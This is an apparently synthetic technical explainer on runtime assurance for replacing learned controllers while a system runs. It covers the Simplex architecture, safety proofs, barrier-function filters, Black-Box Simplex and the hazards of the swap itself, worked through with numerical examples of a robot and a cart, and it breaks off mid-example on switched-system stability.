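# Runtime assurance for replacing learned controllers while a system runs

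## What a hot swap is and what can go wrong

Runtime assurance is a branch of control and software engineering that keeps a system safe while it runs by monitoring it and overriding any component that hasn't been proved correct. In recent work, that component is often a *learned controller*, a function from observations to actions that is produced by training rather than derived from an engineer's equations. It is usually a neural network, and machine-learning researchers also call it a learned policy. Learned controllers can steer robots and drones, and similar functions can choose which program a computer runs next. Developers keep retraining these controllers, and eventually someone wants to install a newer version in a system that is already running. Replacing a controller, or any other component, without stopping the system that uses it is called a *hot swap*.

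### A robot changes controllers in a corridor

Suppose a wheeled robot is carrying parts down a factory corridor. The robot need not be exotic. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network running on a small rover with a camera and a laser scanner. Ten times a second, the factory robot's controller reads the sensors and outputs a speed and a steering angle. Overnight, engineers have trained a better version. At noon, while the robot is moving towards a wall at 2 metres per second, they load the new network and connect its output to the motors, and it starts driving a tenth of a second later.

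Control engineers call the thing under control the *plant*, which here is the robot's body and motors and the relevant part of the corridor. The *state* is the list of numbers that describes the plant at one moment, such as the robot's speed and its distance from the wall. A *safety property* is a condition that must hold at every moment, such as the robot never touching the wall. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) write such conditions as inequalities on the state *x*, of the form φ(*x*) ≥ 0. For the robot, φ is the distance to the wall.

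A robot can satisfy the inequality now and still be unable to avoid violating it later. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car meets the condition because it has not hit anything, but no driver can prevent the crash. The robot is safe only if some available way of driving keeps the condition true from this moment on. Suppose the robot can brake at 2 metres per second squared. From speed *v* it needs *v*²/4 metres to stop, which is one metre at 2 metres per second. The states with at least *v*²/4 metres of room ahead form the *recoverable set* of the braking manoeuvre, meaning the states from which braking provably keeps the robot safe.

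The swap can go wrong in several ways. The new network may be worse than the old one in this corridor. It may also start without the old controller's memory of the last few seconds and cause a lurch while it catches up. Or the engineers may have replaced the network but forgotten to update the file that converts laser readings into metres. This is one reason to think of an update as a set of things that must change together (the *update set*) rather than as a single file.

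### Why passing the tests does not settle it

Engineers should test a new network thoroughly before anyone installs it. Testing catches many faults, but it cannot show that the network is safe in every state. The plainest reason is that there are too many possible inputs to test. A laser scanner that returns 360 distances, each rounded to one of 100 values, has 100³⁶⁰ possible readings, a 1 followed by 720 zeros.

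Sampling is a more serious limitation with neural networks because good behaviour at one point often doesn't guarantee good behaviour nearby. Nesti and colleagues point to adversarial attacks, in which a change to the input too small for a person to notice makes a network give a wrong answer with high confidence, and to distribution shift, in which a network receives inputs its training data lacked. Distribution shift is a worse problem for a controller than for, say, an image classifier, because the controller's own actions determine what it encounters next. A new network that takes corners wider than the old one will bring the robot to places that the old one's driving logs never recorded.

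Counting failures statistically has a different problem, which is the number of operating hours it requires. Commercial aviation, as Hobbs and colleagues note, treats a failure as "extremely improbable" at about one in a billion flight hours. As a standard rule of thumb, *n* hours without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below roughly 3/*n* per hour. Meeting the aviation threshold would therefore take about three billion failure-free hours, or about 340 years of continuous flight by a thousand aircraft. A replacement controller is a different function, so the count restarts at zero with every swap unless there is an argument for carrying over the old evidence.

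Researchers can sometimes prove mathematically that a network behaves as required. For example, they have verified a learned emergency braking system together with a model of the vehicle it brakes. Such a proof holds for the inputs and vehicle model it assumes, and someone still has to show that these match the real vehicle and road conditions.

### Simplex began as a way to upgrade running systems

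The best-known answer to this difficulty is the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha, Danbing Seto and their collaborators developed for hot swaps in the 1990s. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) begins with an example from a factory. A research department had found a change that improved a plant's yield and had demonstrated it on a pilot line. The line manager refused to install it because the technician who wrote the control code had left, and the last attempt to modify that code had taken the whole process down. The refusal was reasonable, but it meant that the plant never improved.

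The usual form of redundancy, in which several machines run identical copies of a program and the majority output is used, did not help with upgrades. Sha and colleagues call this the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old copies outvote the improved ones, and if they upgrade the majority, a bug in the new version can determine the output. Their solution was to let the copies differ, provided each one meets the same stated requirements. They give the example of an airliner's oxygen masks, which are a poor substitute for a pressurised cabin but also keep the passengers alive.

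Simplex implements that idea with three parts. The *untrusted controller* can be arbitrarily complex. The *fallback controller* is simpler and less capable, and engineers verify it in advance. The *decision module* chooses which of the two acts at each step. Names vary between papers, and the fallback is also called the baseline, backup or safe controller. In *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues have the fallback take over whenever the plant would otherwise leave the recoverable set.

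Suppose the fallback in the corridor example is to brake hard. The robot is 1.3 metres from the wall and moving at 2 metres per second when the new network outputs a command to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. If the decision module allowed this for one tenth of a second, the robot would be 1.09 metres from the wall and moving at 2.2 metres per second, but it would need 1.21 metres to stop. The module therefore rejects the command and brakes immediately, and the robot stops 0.3 metres from the wall. This calculation does not depend on how the network works or who trained it, and the safety proofs for Simplex rely on that property.

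The 1995 design also says how to carry out the exchange itself:

1. The system creates the new component next to the old one.
2. The new component receives live inputs, and any stored state it needs, and starts computing. The system monitors its output but does not use it.
3. A manager program waits until that output has settled.
4. The manager turns the old output off and the new one on, after which it can delete the old component.

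The waiting in the third step deals with the lurch but does little about a bug that appears an hour later. The design includes a safety unit for such bugs, a trusted component that contains the fallback. When a subsystem has a safety unit, all traffic between its untrusted components and the rest of the system goes through that unit, so it can lock those components in a safe state.

Sha and colleagues showed this on a personal computer balancing an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless something keeps moving its base. They invited audience members to rewrite the control software while it ran and add any bugs they liked. By their account, the changes could improve the balancing but never degrade it. They don't report how many attempts were made, so this is a demonstration rather than a measurement, though letting strangers choose the bugs is a harder test than choosing them oneself.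 In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) then applied the architecture to a process that semiconductor factories use to deposit thin films from a plasma.

Research on Simplex gradually focused less on upgrades. Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" presented the architecture as a switch between a high-assurance and a high-performance subsystem. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, treated it as a general way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another. Most current work on learned controllers uses Simplex in this general sense, with a single network that doesn't change, but the original purpose of supporting upgrades is more relevant to a network that changes every week.

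### Checking before, watching after

A bad update can be stopped before or after it is installed. A check before installation examines the update itself and accepts or rejects it. Monitoring with a fallback allows the update to be installed, then checks its behavior at every step while it runs.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates how far the second approach can go. Its example pairs a fast, unverified sorting program with a slow, verified one. The fast program can rearrange a list but cannot add, delete or alter items. When it finishes, the system checks in a single pass that the list is in order. If the check fails, or the program exceeds its time limit, the system uses the slow program instead. The output is correct whatever fast program is used, even if, as Sha remarks, a person does the sorting by hand. One could therefore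 swap the fast program daily without checking it beforehand.

In physical systems, there is usually no quick test of whether a steering command is correct. Sha's decision module instead checks whether the system could still recover from the state that would follow the command. If it might not, the module rejects the command. Otherwise, it accepts the command without establishing that it is correct.

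Runtime assurance is attractive for hot swaps because, as Hobbs and colleagues say, engineers need not repeat the verification of the safety mechanism when the main controller changes. But they add that the mechanism is no substitute for having some confidence in that controller. The guarantee depends on a model of the plant. If the factory floor is wet and the robot brakes at half the assumed rate, the recoverable set is wrong and the decision module acts too late. A bad neural network also makes the robot useless, because the fallback keeps stopping it. Someone also has to verify the fallback, which is hard, and Maderbacher and colleagues complain that many papers on Simplex simply assume this has been done.

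A check before installation can catch a missing file or a wrong unit before the robot moves, and it adds no overhead once the system is running. However, it cannot detect conditions that arise only during operation, such as a wet floor.

### The same problem inside an operating system

Hot swaps are also routine in operating system kernels. The *kernel* is the core of an operating system. It divides the processor and memory among programs and communicates with the hardware. Restarting a computer is the simple way to change its kernel, but a restart interrupts every program, and on a server that may interrupt the work of many customers. So operators have good reason to replace parts of the kernel while it runs, whether to close a security hole or to try a better scheduler (the component that decides which program runs next, on which processor, and for how long). A scheduler is a controller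 in the sense used above. Its plant is the computer and its waiting programs, and one safety property would be that no program waits forever.

Code inside the kernel can normally reach all of the machine's memory, so one stray write can crash the whole machine. Linux, the kernel that runs most of the world's servers, therefore offers *eBPF*, a restricted way to load small programs into the kernel while it runs. Before a program loads, the *eBPF verifier* works through the paths that execution could take and tracks the values each variable could hold. It rejects the program if it cannot establish that every memory access stays within bounds and that the program ends. It also rejects some harmless programs because it cannot prove them safe.

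The verifier's check happens almost entirely before installation, and it is strict but covers a narrow set of properties. A scheduler can respect every memory limit, return promptly each time the kernel calls it, and still never pick a particular program to run. The gap is wider for learned schedulers, because badly trained weights (the numbers inside a neural network) break no memory rule and cause no endless loop, so a bad scheduler can pass as easily as a good one. A scheduler also consists of several functions that have to work together. Linux groups eBPF programs into one component through a mechanism named struct_ops, and verifying each program doesn't establish that the group makes sense as a whole.

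### No single safeguard is enough

Neither defence catches what the other misses, and researchers in the field now mostly argue for using both. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) do so in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, which covers vehicles, drones and robots that incorporate large general-purpose models. They think design, testing and formal verification all help, but none can guarantee that a system will meet only the situations its makers foresaw, so they use a Simplex layer to handle the rest. They also write that proofs, test results and field records "should not be collapsed into a single confidence score". For example, testing can suggest how close to a wall the decision module should let the robot get, but that threshold remains an empirical estimate even when a verified module applies it.

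Zheng and colleagues' paper is a fourteen-author research agenda that grew out of a seminar, so it offers informed opinion rather than experimental evidence. They hope that if a new component demonstrably provides the same guarantees to neighbouring components as the old one did (such as using the same units and answering within the same time), engineers should only have to redo the part of the safety argument that the change affects. They list a framework for doing this among the goals for future research.

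## Proofs that a verified fallback protects against any replacement controller

In the corridor example, the decision module kept the robot off the wall by rejecting one bad command. A robot that runs for years receives hundreds of millions of commands, so engineers need an argument that covers all of them. The usual argument is a short proof by induction, which holds for any controller, including one installed while the robot is running.

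### The theorem

The decision module picks a command at the start of each period, which has a fixed length, such as a tenth of a second. The command applies until the next period begins. Reach(*x*, *u*) is the set of all states that the plant could pass through during one period if it starts in state *x* and receives command *u*. The set allows for any disturbance, such as a slope or a gust of wind, within a stated range.

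Let *A* be the states that satisfy the safety property, *R* the recoverable set, and *b*(*x*) the fallback's command in state *x*. Let ℓₖ be whatever command the learned controller outputs in period *k*. The theorem has four premises:

- **Safety:** every state in *R* is also in *A*.
- **Closure:** if *x* is in *R*, then all of Reach(*x*, *b*(*x*)) is in *R*. The fallback never leads out of the set.
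- **Decision rule:** in state *x*ₖ, the module applies ℓₖ if all of Reach(*x*ₖ, ℓₖ) is in *R*, and applies *b*(*x*ₖ) otherwise.
- **Start:** the first state, *x*₀, is in *R*.

If these hold, the plant stays in *A* at every moment from then on, whatever the commands ℓ₀, ℓ₁, ℓ₂, … are. The learned controller may act for one more period only if the fallback could still keep the plant in *A* from any state that period might lead to.

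To prove it, suppose the plant is in *R* at the start of period *k*. If the module applies the learned command, the decision rule keeps the plant in *R* throughout the period. If the module applies the fallback's command, closure keeps it there. Either way, the plant is still in *R* when period *k* + 1 begins. Since the plant started in *R*, by induction it never leaves, and every state in *R* is safe. Hobbs and colleagues give this argument for a plant without disturbances. They call a set that satisfies closure *forward invariant*.

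The premises describe the plant, the fallback, the set and the rule, but not the learned controller, which only supplies commands for the module to test. The proof would still hold if those commands came from one network for the first 5,000 periods and a different one afterwards, or from a random number generator. The learned controller can therefore be replaced while the system runs without a new proof. The theorem covers only safety, so a bad network can still leave the robot unable to do its task.

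Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (unmanned aircraft systems), proved a version of the theorem at NASA with PVS, a program that checks each logical step of a proof. Their plant moves continuously, and their monitor checks a switching condition at intervals of at most τ seconds. Their rule reduces the safety of the whole system to three obligations:

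1. The system starts safe, and either the switching condition holds or the plant is in a state where the fallback may take over.
2. While the untrusted controller runs under the monitor, the system stays safe, and whenever the switching condition fails, the plant is in such a takeover state.
3. From any takeover state, the fallback keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

The obligation about monitored running mentions the untrusted controller, but in the NASA examples the only facts the proof uses about it are limits on the aircraft's motion, such as a top speed. The proof therefore also covers any replacement that can't exceed those limits. It is better to enforce them with a clamp after the network than to rely on the network to stay within them. The clamp, as Hobbs and colleagues describe, cuts any command outside the permitted range back to that range.

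One of the NASA examples shows how the checking interval, τ, affects when the fallback must take over. Two drones approach each other head-on between buildings, and the fallback makes one of them move sideways. They must stay *D* metres apart in at least one direction. Moving *D* metres sideways at acceleration *A* takes √(2*D*/*A*) seconds, during which the drones approach each other at up to twice their top speed *V*. The fallback must therefore take over while the gap is at least *D* + 2*V*(τ + √(2*D*/*A*)). At a top speed of 20 m/s, checking once a second instead of ten times a second adds 36 metres to that gap.

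### A cart, a wall and weak brakes

A cart is moving towards a wall at 10 m/s. It can brake at 5 m/s² and accelerate at 3 m/s², and the decision module acts every 0.1 seconds. The fallback brakes fully until the cart stops. Stopping from speed *v* takes *v*²/10 metres, so the recoverable set contains every state with at least that much clear track ahead.

The worst command the module could let through is full acceleration. In one period the cart would cover 10 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² = 1.015 metres and reach 10.3 m/s. Braking from that speed takes 10.3²/10 = 10.609 metres. The total is 11.624 metres, so at 10 m/s the fallback must take over when the cart is less than about 11.62 metres from the wall.

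Suppose engineers have just installed a new network, and it outputs full acceleration when the cart is 12 metres from the wall. The module allows this. A tenth of a second later, the cart is 10.985 metres away and moving at 10.3 m/s. The network outputs full acceleration again, which would leave the cart 9.940 metres away at 10.6 m/s, when it would need 11.236 metres to stop. The module therefore brakes instead, and the cart stops 0.376 metres from the wall.

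The 11.62-metre rule assumes the worst possible command, so the module can apply it without reading the actual one. A module that reads each command can be more permissive. If the network commands coasting at 10 m/s, one period covers 1 metre and braking takes another 10, so the module can allow the command at distances down to 11 metres.

Suppose the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², perhaps because the floor is wet, while the module still assumes 5. Nothing changes until the fallback takes over at 10.985 metres and 10.3 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes 10.3²/8 = 13.26 metres, so the cart hits the wall at about 4.3 m/s. The module followed its rule correctly both times. The cart was already unable to stop in time before the new network did anything, because stopping from 10 m/s takes 12.5 metres with these brakes and the cart had only 12. The fallback should have taken over at 14.28 metres.

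*RSimplex*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, makes the same point about physical failures in general. Such a failure changes how the plant moves, so a Simplex design for the healthy plant may not work for the damaged one. For the cart, the simplest remedy is to design for the weakest brakes it might have. If the model allows any braking rate from 4 to 5 m/s², the recoverable set shrinks to the states with at least *v*²/8 metres ahead, and the proof covers the wet floor. But the fallback then takes over 2.65 metres earlier, even on a dry floor.

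### Finding the recoverable set

School physics is enough to calculate the recoverable set for a cart. For most plants, the set is much harder to find. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), the main constraint on a safe switching rule is how engineers describe this set.

One method is to look for a *barrier function*, a formula that is positive inside the set and zero on its edge. For the cart with good brakes, one barrier function is *h* = 10*d* − *v*², where *d* is the distance to the wall, and the recoverable set is where *h* ≥ 0. Under full braking, *d* falls at rate *v* and *v* falls at rate 5, so *h* changes at a rate of −10*v* + 10*v* = 0. Since *h* stays constant, a cart that starts in the set stays in it. By a theorem Nagumo published in 1942, checking that *h* isn't falling at the edge of the set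 is enough to prove this for suitably smooth systems.

A *Lyapunov function* works like a measure of energy that keeps falling under the fallback until the plant comes to rest, so any region where the function is below a fixed level satisfies closure. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a weight on a damped spring, which counts as safe while its position *x*₁ and velocity *x*₂ both lie between −1 and 1. The function 1.2*x*₁² + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 1.1*x*₂² falls at a rate of 0.2*x*₁² + 2*x*₂², and the states where it is at most 1 form an ellipse that covers about 69% of the safe square. Some states in the rest of the square are also recoverable, but this function isn't enough to prove it, so the decision module would switch to the fallback there unnecessarily.

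There is no general method for finding either kind of function. When polynomials describe the plant's motion, sum-of-squares optimisation can search for one automatically, using a moderate to high amount of computation. Another approach solves the Hamilton–Jacobi equations, which describe the boundary of the recoverable set, on a grid of states. With 100 values for each number in the state, the cart needs a grid of 10,000 points. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers*, by Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, models a single F-16 with 16 numbers (CPS are cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment). A grid of the same fineness for that model would have 10³² points, more than any computer can store.

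*Reachability analysis* follows sets of states rather than single states. The program starts with a small block of states and computes further blocks that together contain every state the fallback could lead to. If the new blocks eventually fall inside the old ones, and none contains an unsafe state, their union satisfies closure. This can fail even when the fallback is safe, because each block has to be slightly larger than the exact set of states it represents. The excess accumulates, and the new blocks may never fall inside the old ones. Maderbacher and colleagues point out that the underlying question is undecidable for models that mix continuous motion with sudden changes of mode, so no algorithm can answer it in every case.

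The method was tested on a simulated racing car, modelled as a single point with a position, heading and speed. Computing the first recoverable set took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer, and each later test of whether to switch took about 10 milliseconds. The first set was too cautious, so the system enlarges it while the car drives. When a command would lead outside the known set, the system tries to prove that the fallback could recover from there too, which takes less than a second. Each successful proof adds a block of new states to the set. Raising the block size from 0.25 to 1 cut the number of extensions from 2,945 to 803, but the fallback had to act 268 times instead of 123, because the proof fails more often for a larger block.

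The 20-minute computation depends on the plant and the fallback, so swapping the controller doesn't require repeating it. The extensions, however, depend on where the current controller tends to go. Maderbacher and colleagues saw many in the first lap and about 40 per lap later. A new network that takes a different line through the corners would presumably require new proofs, and the car would be slower, though no less safe, until they were finished.

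A module can also avoid computing a large set. Hobbs and colleagues describe one that uses only a small set of states that is easy to verify, such as those in which a car is at rest or an aircraft is flying in a safe circle. At each decision, the module simulates the fallback from the state the learned command would lead to. It allows the command if the simulated path stays safe and ends in the small set. One simulation takes little computation, even for a plant with many state variables. But the longer the simulated path, the more a small error in the model affects where it ends, and a simulation that computes only separate points can miss a violation between them. If the plant is subject to disturbances, the module also has to follow every path they could cause, which again requires reachability analysis, though on a smaller scale.

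### Altering the command instead of replacing it

A Simplex module either accepts the learned command or discards it, whereas a *safety filter* based on a barrier function *h* outputs, at every step, the permitted command closest to the network's. A permitted command must not make *h* fall too fast. The usual condition is that the rate of change of *h* is at least −γ*h*, for some positive constant γ that the engineer chooses. Far from the edge, *h* is large and the condition hardly restricts the command, but at the edge *h* is zero and must not fall at all.

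For the cart, with γ = 2 per second, the condition limits acceleration to at most −5 + (10*d* − *v*²)/*v*. At 10 m/s this limit is *d* − 15. The filter starts to limit the network 18 metres from the wall, where it still allows the full 3 m/s². At 15 metres it allows only coasting, at 12 metres it requires braking at 3 m/s², and at 10 metres it requires full braking. The Simplex module would not have intervened until 11.62 metres, and would then have braked fully. A larger γ makes the filter act later and more sharply. These figures assume that the filter revises its command continuously. A filter that acts ten times a second needs extra margin.

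The proof for filters also doesn't depend on the learned controller, so it still holds when that controller is replaced while the system runs. Hobbs and colleagues describe the Robotarium, a laboratory whose small robots anyone can program over the internet. Verifying every visitor's code would take far too long, so the operators pass the commands through a barrier-function filter that prevents collisions. Each new experiment amounts to replacing the controller behind the filter with an unknown one.

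The choice between the two designs depends mostly on what the engineers have available. A filter needs an accurate formula for how commands affect the plant, and it solves a small optimisation problem at every step. In its basic form it needs no separate fallback, although Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping one in case the optimisation finds no solution. A switch needs a fallback but very little computing. The filter is smoother in the cart example, but papers disagree on whether this holds generally. Near the edge of the set, the output can jump back and forth, which is called chatter. Hobbs and colleagues associate chatter with switching and regard filters as the remedy. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* counts chatter as a weakness of safety filters and recommends Simplex for systems with little computing power.

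### When nobody can verify the fallback

Verifying a fallback in advance may be impossible for something like a group of aircraft that have to avoid one another. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, drop this requirement. Their fallback can be another neural network, and it can be wrong. Instead of trusting it, the decision module always keeps a stored plan that it has checked itself. Each period goes as follows:

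1. The learned controller outputs a command.
2. The fallback builds a sequence that begins with this command and continues with others meant to bring the plant to safety.
3. The decision module checks whether the sequence is *permanently safe*. This means that the plant would stay in safe states, under every disturbance in the stated range, if it received each command in turn and then the last one forever.
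4. If the check succeeds, the module stores the new sequence in place of the old one. If the check fails or takes too long, the module keeps the old one.
5. The module applies the first command of the stored sequence and removes it, unless it is the only one left.

For the cart, a sequence can be as short as "accelerate, brake", because the last command repeats until the cart stops and then holds it still. At 12 metres and 10 m/s, the module finds this sequence safe, stores it, and applies "accelerate". One period later, only "brake" remains in storage. The fallback offers "accelerate, brake" again, but the module finds that the cart would now hit the wall, so it applies the stored "brake". The cart stops 0.376 metres from the wall, as before. It would have stopped there even if the fallback had crashed after the first period and offered nothing.

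The safety theorem assumes that the system begins with a permanently safe sequence in storage, that the decision module accepts only permanently safe sequences, and that the model of the plant is accurate. The proof is again by induction. The module replaces a permanently safe sequence only with another one, and when it applies the first command, the rest of the sequence is permanently safe from the state that follows. The plant therefore has a safe plan at every step, regardless of what the learned controller and the fallback output.

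This result is stronger than the original theorem for hot swaps because engineers can replace the fallback as well as the learned controller without repeating the proof. Changes to the decision module or its model still require new verification.

A module that rejects every new sequence would satisfy the safety theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem about usefulness. The learned controller keeps control at every step if each of its commands leaves some permanently safe sequence available, the fallback always finds such a sequence when one exists, and the module accepts every safe sequence. A poor fallback therefore reduces performance but not safety.

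The difficulty has moved to the decision module. For the cart, the original module only had to compare 10*d* with *v*², while a Black-Box module has to analyse a whole plan within a fraction of a second. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard, although they managed it for simulated groups of F-16s. Unlike a verified fallback, which reads the sensors and corrects for a gust of wind, a stored plan is a fixed list of commands, so it has to be safe under every gust in the range. Plans that end with the vehicle parked are easier to check for this reason.

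### What the proofs take for granted

All of these proofs are about a model, so they may not hold when the plant doesn't match it, as with the weak brakes. Allowing for a range of disturbances helps, but someone has to choose the range, and a wider one restricts the learned controller more. The model also includes the surroundings. If a worker leaves a pallet in the corridor and the model doesn't include it, the cart could hit the pallet while keeping a safe distance from the wall.

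The proofs assume that the module knows the true state, but a real module has only sensor readings. Suppose the cart's range finder overstates the distance to the wall by half a metre. The module then permits full acceleration at a true distance of 11.5 metres, and the cart hits the wall at about 1.1 m/s. Engineers can allow for a known error by defining the recoverable set with extra distance to the wall. For failures they can't bound, Hobbs and colleagues suggest checking that readings fall within a reasonable range and that each component regularly signals that it is still running. These checks detect a sensor that has stopped working more easily than one with a small error.

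The proof depends on timing as well as distance. If the module misses one decision in the cart example and the network accelerates the cart for another tenth of a second, the fallback takes control 9.94 metres from the wall at 10.6 m/s, and the cart hits the wall at 3.6 m/s. The period in the proof must therefore be the longest possible time between decisions, including the time the brakes take to respond.

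The safety property also has to include everything people care about. Full braking keeps the cart off the wall, but it may throw the load onto someone walking alongside. The proof covers this only if the engineers wrote it into the property.

Finally, the learned code must not be able to interfere with the decision module or the fallback. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) warns that drawing components as separate boxes doesn't make them independent. Engineers have to examine everything the components share, including sensors, power, processors, communication and memory. The fallback should also be a different kind of controller. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that copies of a learned component tend to share its design faults, which is a reason not to use an earlier version of a network as the fallback for a newer one. Mehmood and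 colleagues recommend running the untrusted controllers on separate hardware, with a time limit after which the decision module stops waiting for them. Without this separation, a new network stuck in an endless loop could take up the processor that the braking code needs, and the cart would hit the wall even though the proof was correct.

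## How the swap itself can break the guarantee

The proofs so far assume that the decision module, the fallback and the plant model stay the same when learned controllers are replaced. A real update takes time, usually runs on the same computer as the braking code, and often changes more than the network's weights. Any of these can temporarily violate one of the theorem's four premises (safety, closure, the decision rule and the start condition), even if all four hold before and after the swap.

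### Who is in control at each step

While the computer loads the new network, the old one is still driving. Reading a large file into memory can delay the module's next decision. Engineers can give the module its own processor, or prove the theorem for a longer period and use that version during loading. The cart from the previous section moves at 10 m/s, brakes at 5 m/s² and accelerates at up to 3 m/s². If the longest possible delay is half a second, the cart could cover 5.375 metres in that time and reach 11.5 m/s. The fallback would then have to take over when the cart is 18.6 metres from the wall, instead of 11.62.

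The old controller also drives while the system checks the update. The check is harmless if it runs on spare capacity, but its result can go out of date. If someone replaces a file between the check and the installation, the system installs an unchecked file. A common precaution is to compute a fingerprint of the files (a short number that changes if any part of them does) during the check, then recompute it just before installation and compare the two.

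The old controller also stays in charge during the next step, the transfer of internal memory. Many controllers store information about the recent past, such as a running average of laser readings. Copying this from the old network to the new one works only if both use the numbers in the same way, and two separately trained networks generally don't. It is safer to let the new network build its own memory from live inputs while its output is disconnected, as in the 1995 Simplex design. If the memory is still wrong, the robot may lurch, but the theorem holds.

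The fallback's memory matters more. In the theorem, the fallback's command is *b*(*x*), which depends only on the plant's state. Suppose a drone's fallback holds a constant height and has estimated during the flight how much extra thrust the cargo requires. Its command depends on that stored estimate, *m*, as well as on *x*, so closure has to hold for a set of pairs (*x*, *m*). If the swap resets *m* to zero, the pair can leave this set even though the drone hasn't moved. With cargo that weighs a fifth as much as the drone, the fallback would supply only 83% of the thrust needed to hover. If it took a second to react, the drone would fall about 0.8 metres. Black-Box Simplex has a similar weakness, because a swap that erases the stored plan leaves the module with no safe command to apply.

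In the short time it takes to pass control from the old network to the new one, the module might test the old network's command while the motors receive the new one's. Suppose the cart is 11 metres from the wall and the old network commands coasting, which the module allows. If the motors instead receive the new network's command for full acceleration, then a tenth of a second later the cart is 9.985 metres from the wall and moving at 10.3 m/s. It needs 10.609 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at 2.5 m/s. The simplest protection is to connect only the decision module to the motors and have it send exactly the command it tested. If neither network has supplied a command in time, the module should send the fallback's command.

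Once the new network is in control, the system can retire the old one, but this causes trouble if something still depends on it. For example, the decision module may read a conversion table that came with the old version, and deleting the table would stop the module. Deleting the old network also removes the quickest remedy if the new one performs badly, so it makes sense to keep the old one in memory for a while.

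### Parts that work separately and fail together

A robot's update set, the parts that must change together, typically includes the network's weights, the scaling that converts sensor readings into the network's inputs, the output limits, and the monitor's settings.

Suppose the old network took speeds in kilometres per hour, and engineers trained the new one on metres per second. They install the new weights but forget to update the input scaling. The weights pass their own check because the file is intact, the layers have the right sizes and the network drove well in simulation. The scaling passes its own check because it has worked for a year. But it still outputs kilometres per hour, so the new network receives speeds that are 3.6 times too high.

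The corridor robot now enters a bend with a radius of 5 metres at 2 m/s. The network has learned to steer less at higher speeds, because the same steering angle turns a fast robot more quickly than a slow one. It receives a speed of 7.2 and outputs an angle about 3.6 times too small. The robot follows a curve with a radius of roughly 18 metres and heads for the outer wall.

If the decision module has its own speed reading, it can still stop the cart in time when the new network receives speed in the wrong units, because the theorem already covers bad controllers. The obvious repair is more dangerous because it can remove the safety guarantee while correcting the network's input. Suppose engineers change the scaling file to metres per second, but the module reads the same file and still treats its values as kilometres per hour. When the cart is moving at 10 m/s, the module calculates with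 10 km/h, or 2.78 m/s. Its takeover distance falls from 11.62 metres to 1.24, and the cart hits the wall at 9.4 m/s with its brakes fully on.

Checking each part separately can't reveal either fault. A *set-level validator* examines the complete set before installation, and the Linux kernel has such a check for some of its components. For the robot, a validator could compare the units declared for each part, or run the assembled set on recorded sensor readings for which engineers know the correct outputs. Comparing declarations is quick but depends on people filling them in correctly. Replaying recordings can also reveal mismatches that nobody declared, but only if they affect the recorded situations.

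All parts of the set also have to change at once. If the system replaces the weights first and the scaling a moment later, it briefly runs the new weights with the old scaling, and a power failure could leave it that way. Four parts with two versions each can form 16 combinations, and engineers have normally tested only two of them. The system can avoid mixing versions by assembling the complete new set alongside the old one and then, between two decisions, switching a single reference from the old set to the new one.

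### Swaps that need a new proof

According to Hobbs and colleagues, changes to the main controller don't require reverification, but an update set often includes other changes too. Whether the set needs a new proof depends on which of its parts appear in the theorem.

| What the update changes | What it affects in the proof | New proof needed? |
|---|---|---|
| The network's weights, memory and private input scaling | Nothing | No |
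| Limits on speed or acceleration that the proof uses | The states the plant can reach in one period | Yes, if the limits are looser |
| The model of the plant | The states the plant can reach, and therefore closure | Yes |
| The fallback | Closure and the recoverable set | Yes |
| The module's thresholds or sensor scaling | The decision rule | Yes, unless the module only becomes more cautious |

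The last row has an exception because a module may always intervene earlier than it has to. Testing learned commands against a smaller set inside the original recoverable set does not break the guarantee, as long as the fallback keeps the plant in the original set.

Even with a new proof, engineers can safely install a new fallback only when the start premise holds for the *new* recoverable set. Suppose they replace the cart's fallback with one that brakes at only 4 m/s², so that the load doesn't shift. This fallback needs *v*²/8 metres to stop. A cart moving at 10 m/s, 11 metres from the wall, is in the old recoverable set but not in the new one, which requires 12.5 metres at that speed. If engineers make the swap at that point and the new fallback has to act immediately, the cart hits the wall at 3.5 m/s, although both proofs are correct.

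The system should therefore wait until the state lies in both sets. If that doesn't happen by itself, the old fallback can move the state there. Braking at 5 m/s² from 11 metres away, it slows the cart to 6.3 m/s by the time the wall is 5 metres away, and the gentler fallback can also stop the cart from there. For a vehicle that can park safely, the easiest policy is to replace the fallback while the vehicle is parked.

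### Two stable controllers that diverge together

A system is stable, as the term is used here, if it settles at its target after a disturbance. The safety theorem holds under any pattern of switching between controllers, but switching can make a system unstable even if it is stable under each controller alone.

The usual example goes back to Branicky (1998), in *Multiple Lyapunov functions and other analysis tools for switched and hybrid systems*. TU Delft's *Modeling & Control of Hybrid Systems*, a set of lecture slides, presents it with two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which are both zero at the target. Each controller produces motion of the form *ẋ* = *Ax*, where *ẋ* is the rate of change of the state. In the notation below, a semicolon separates the rows of a matrix:

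- Controller 1: *A*₁ = [−1, 10; −100, −1]
- Controller 2: *A*₂ = [−1, 100; −10, −1]

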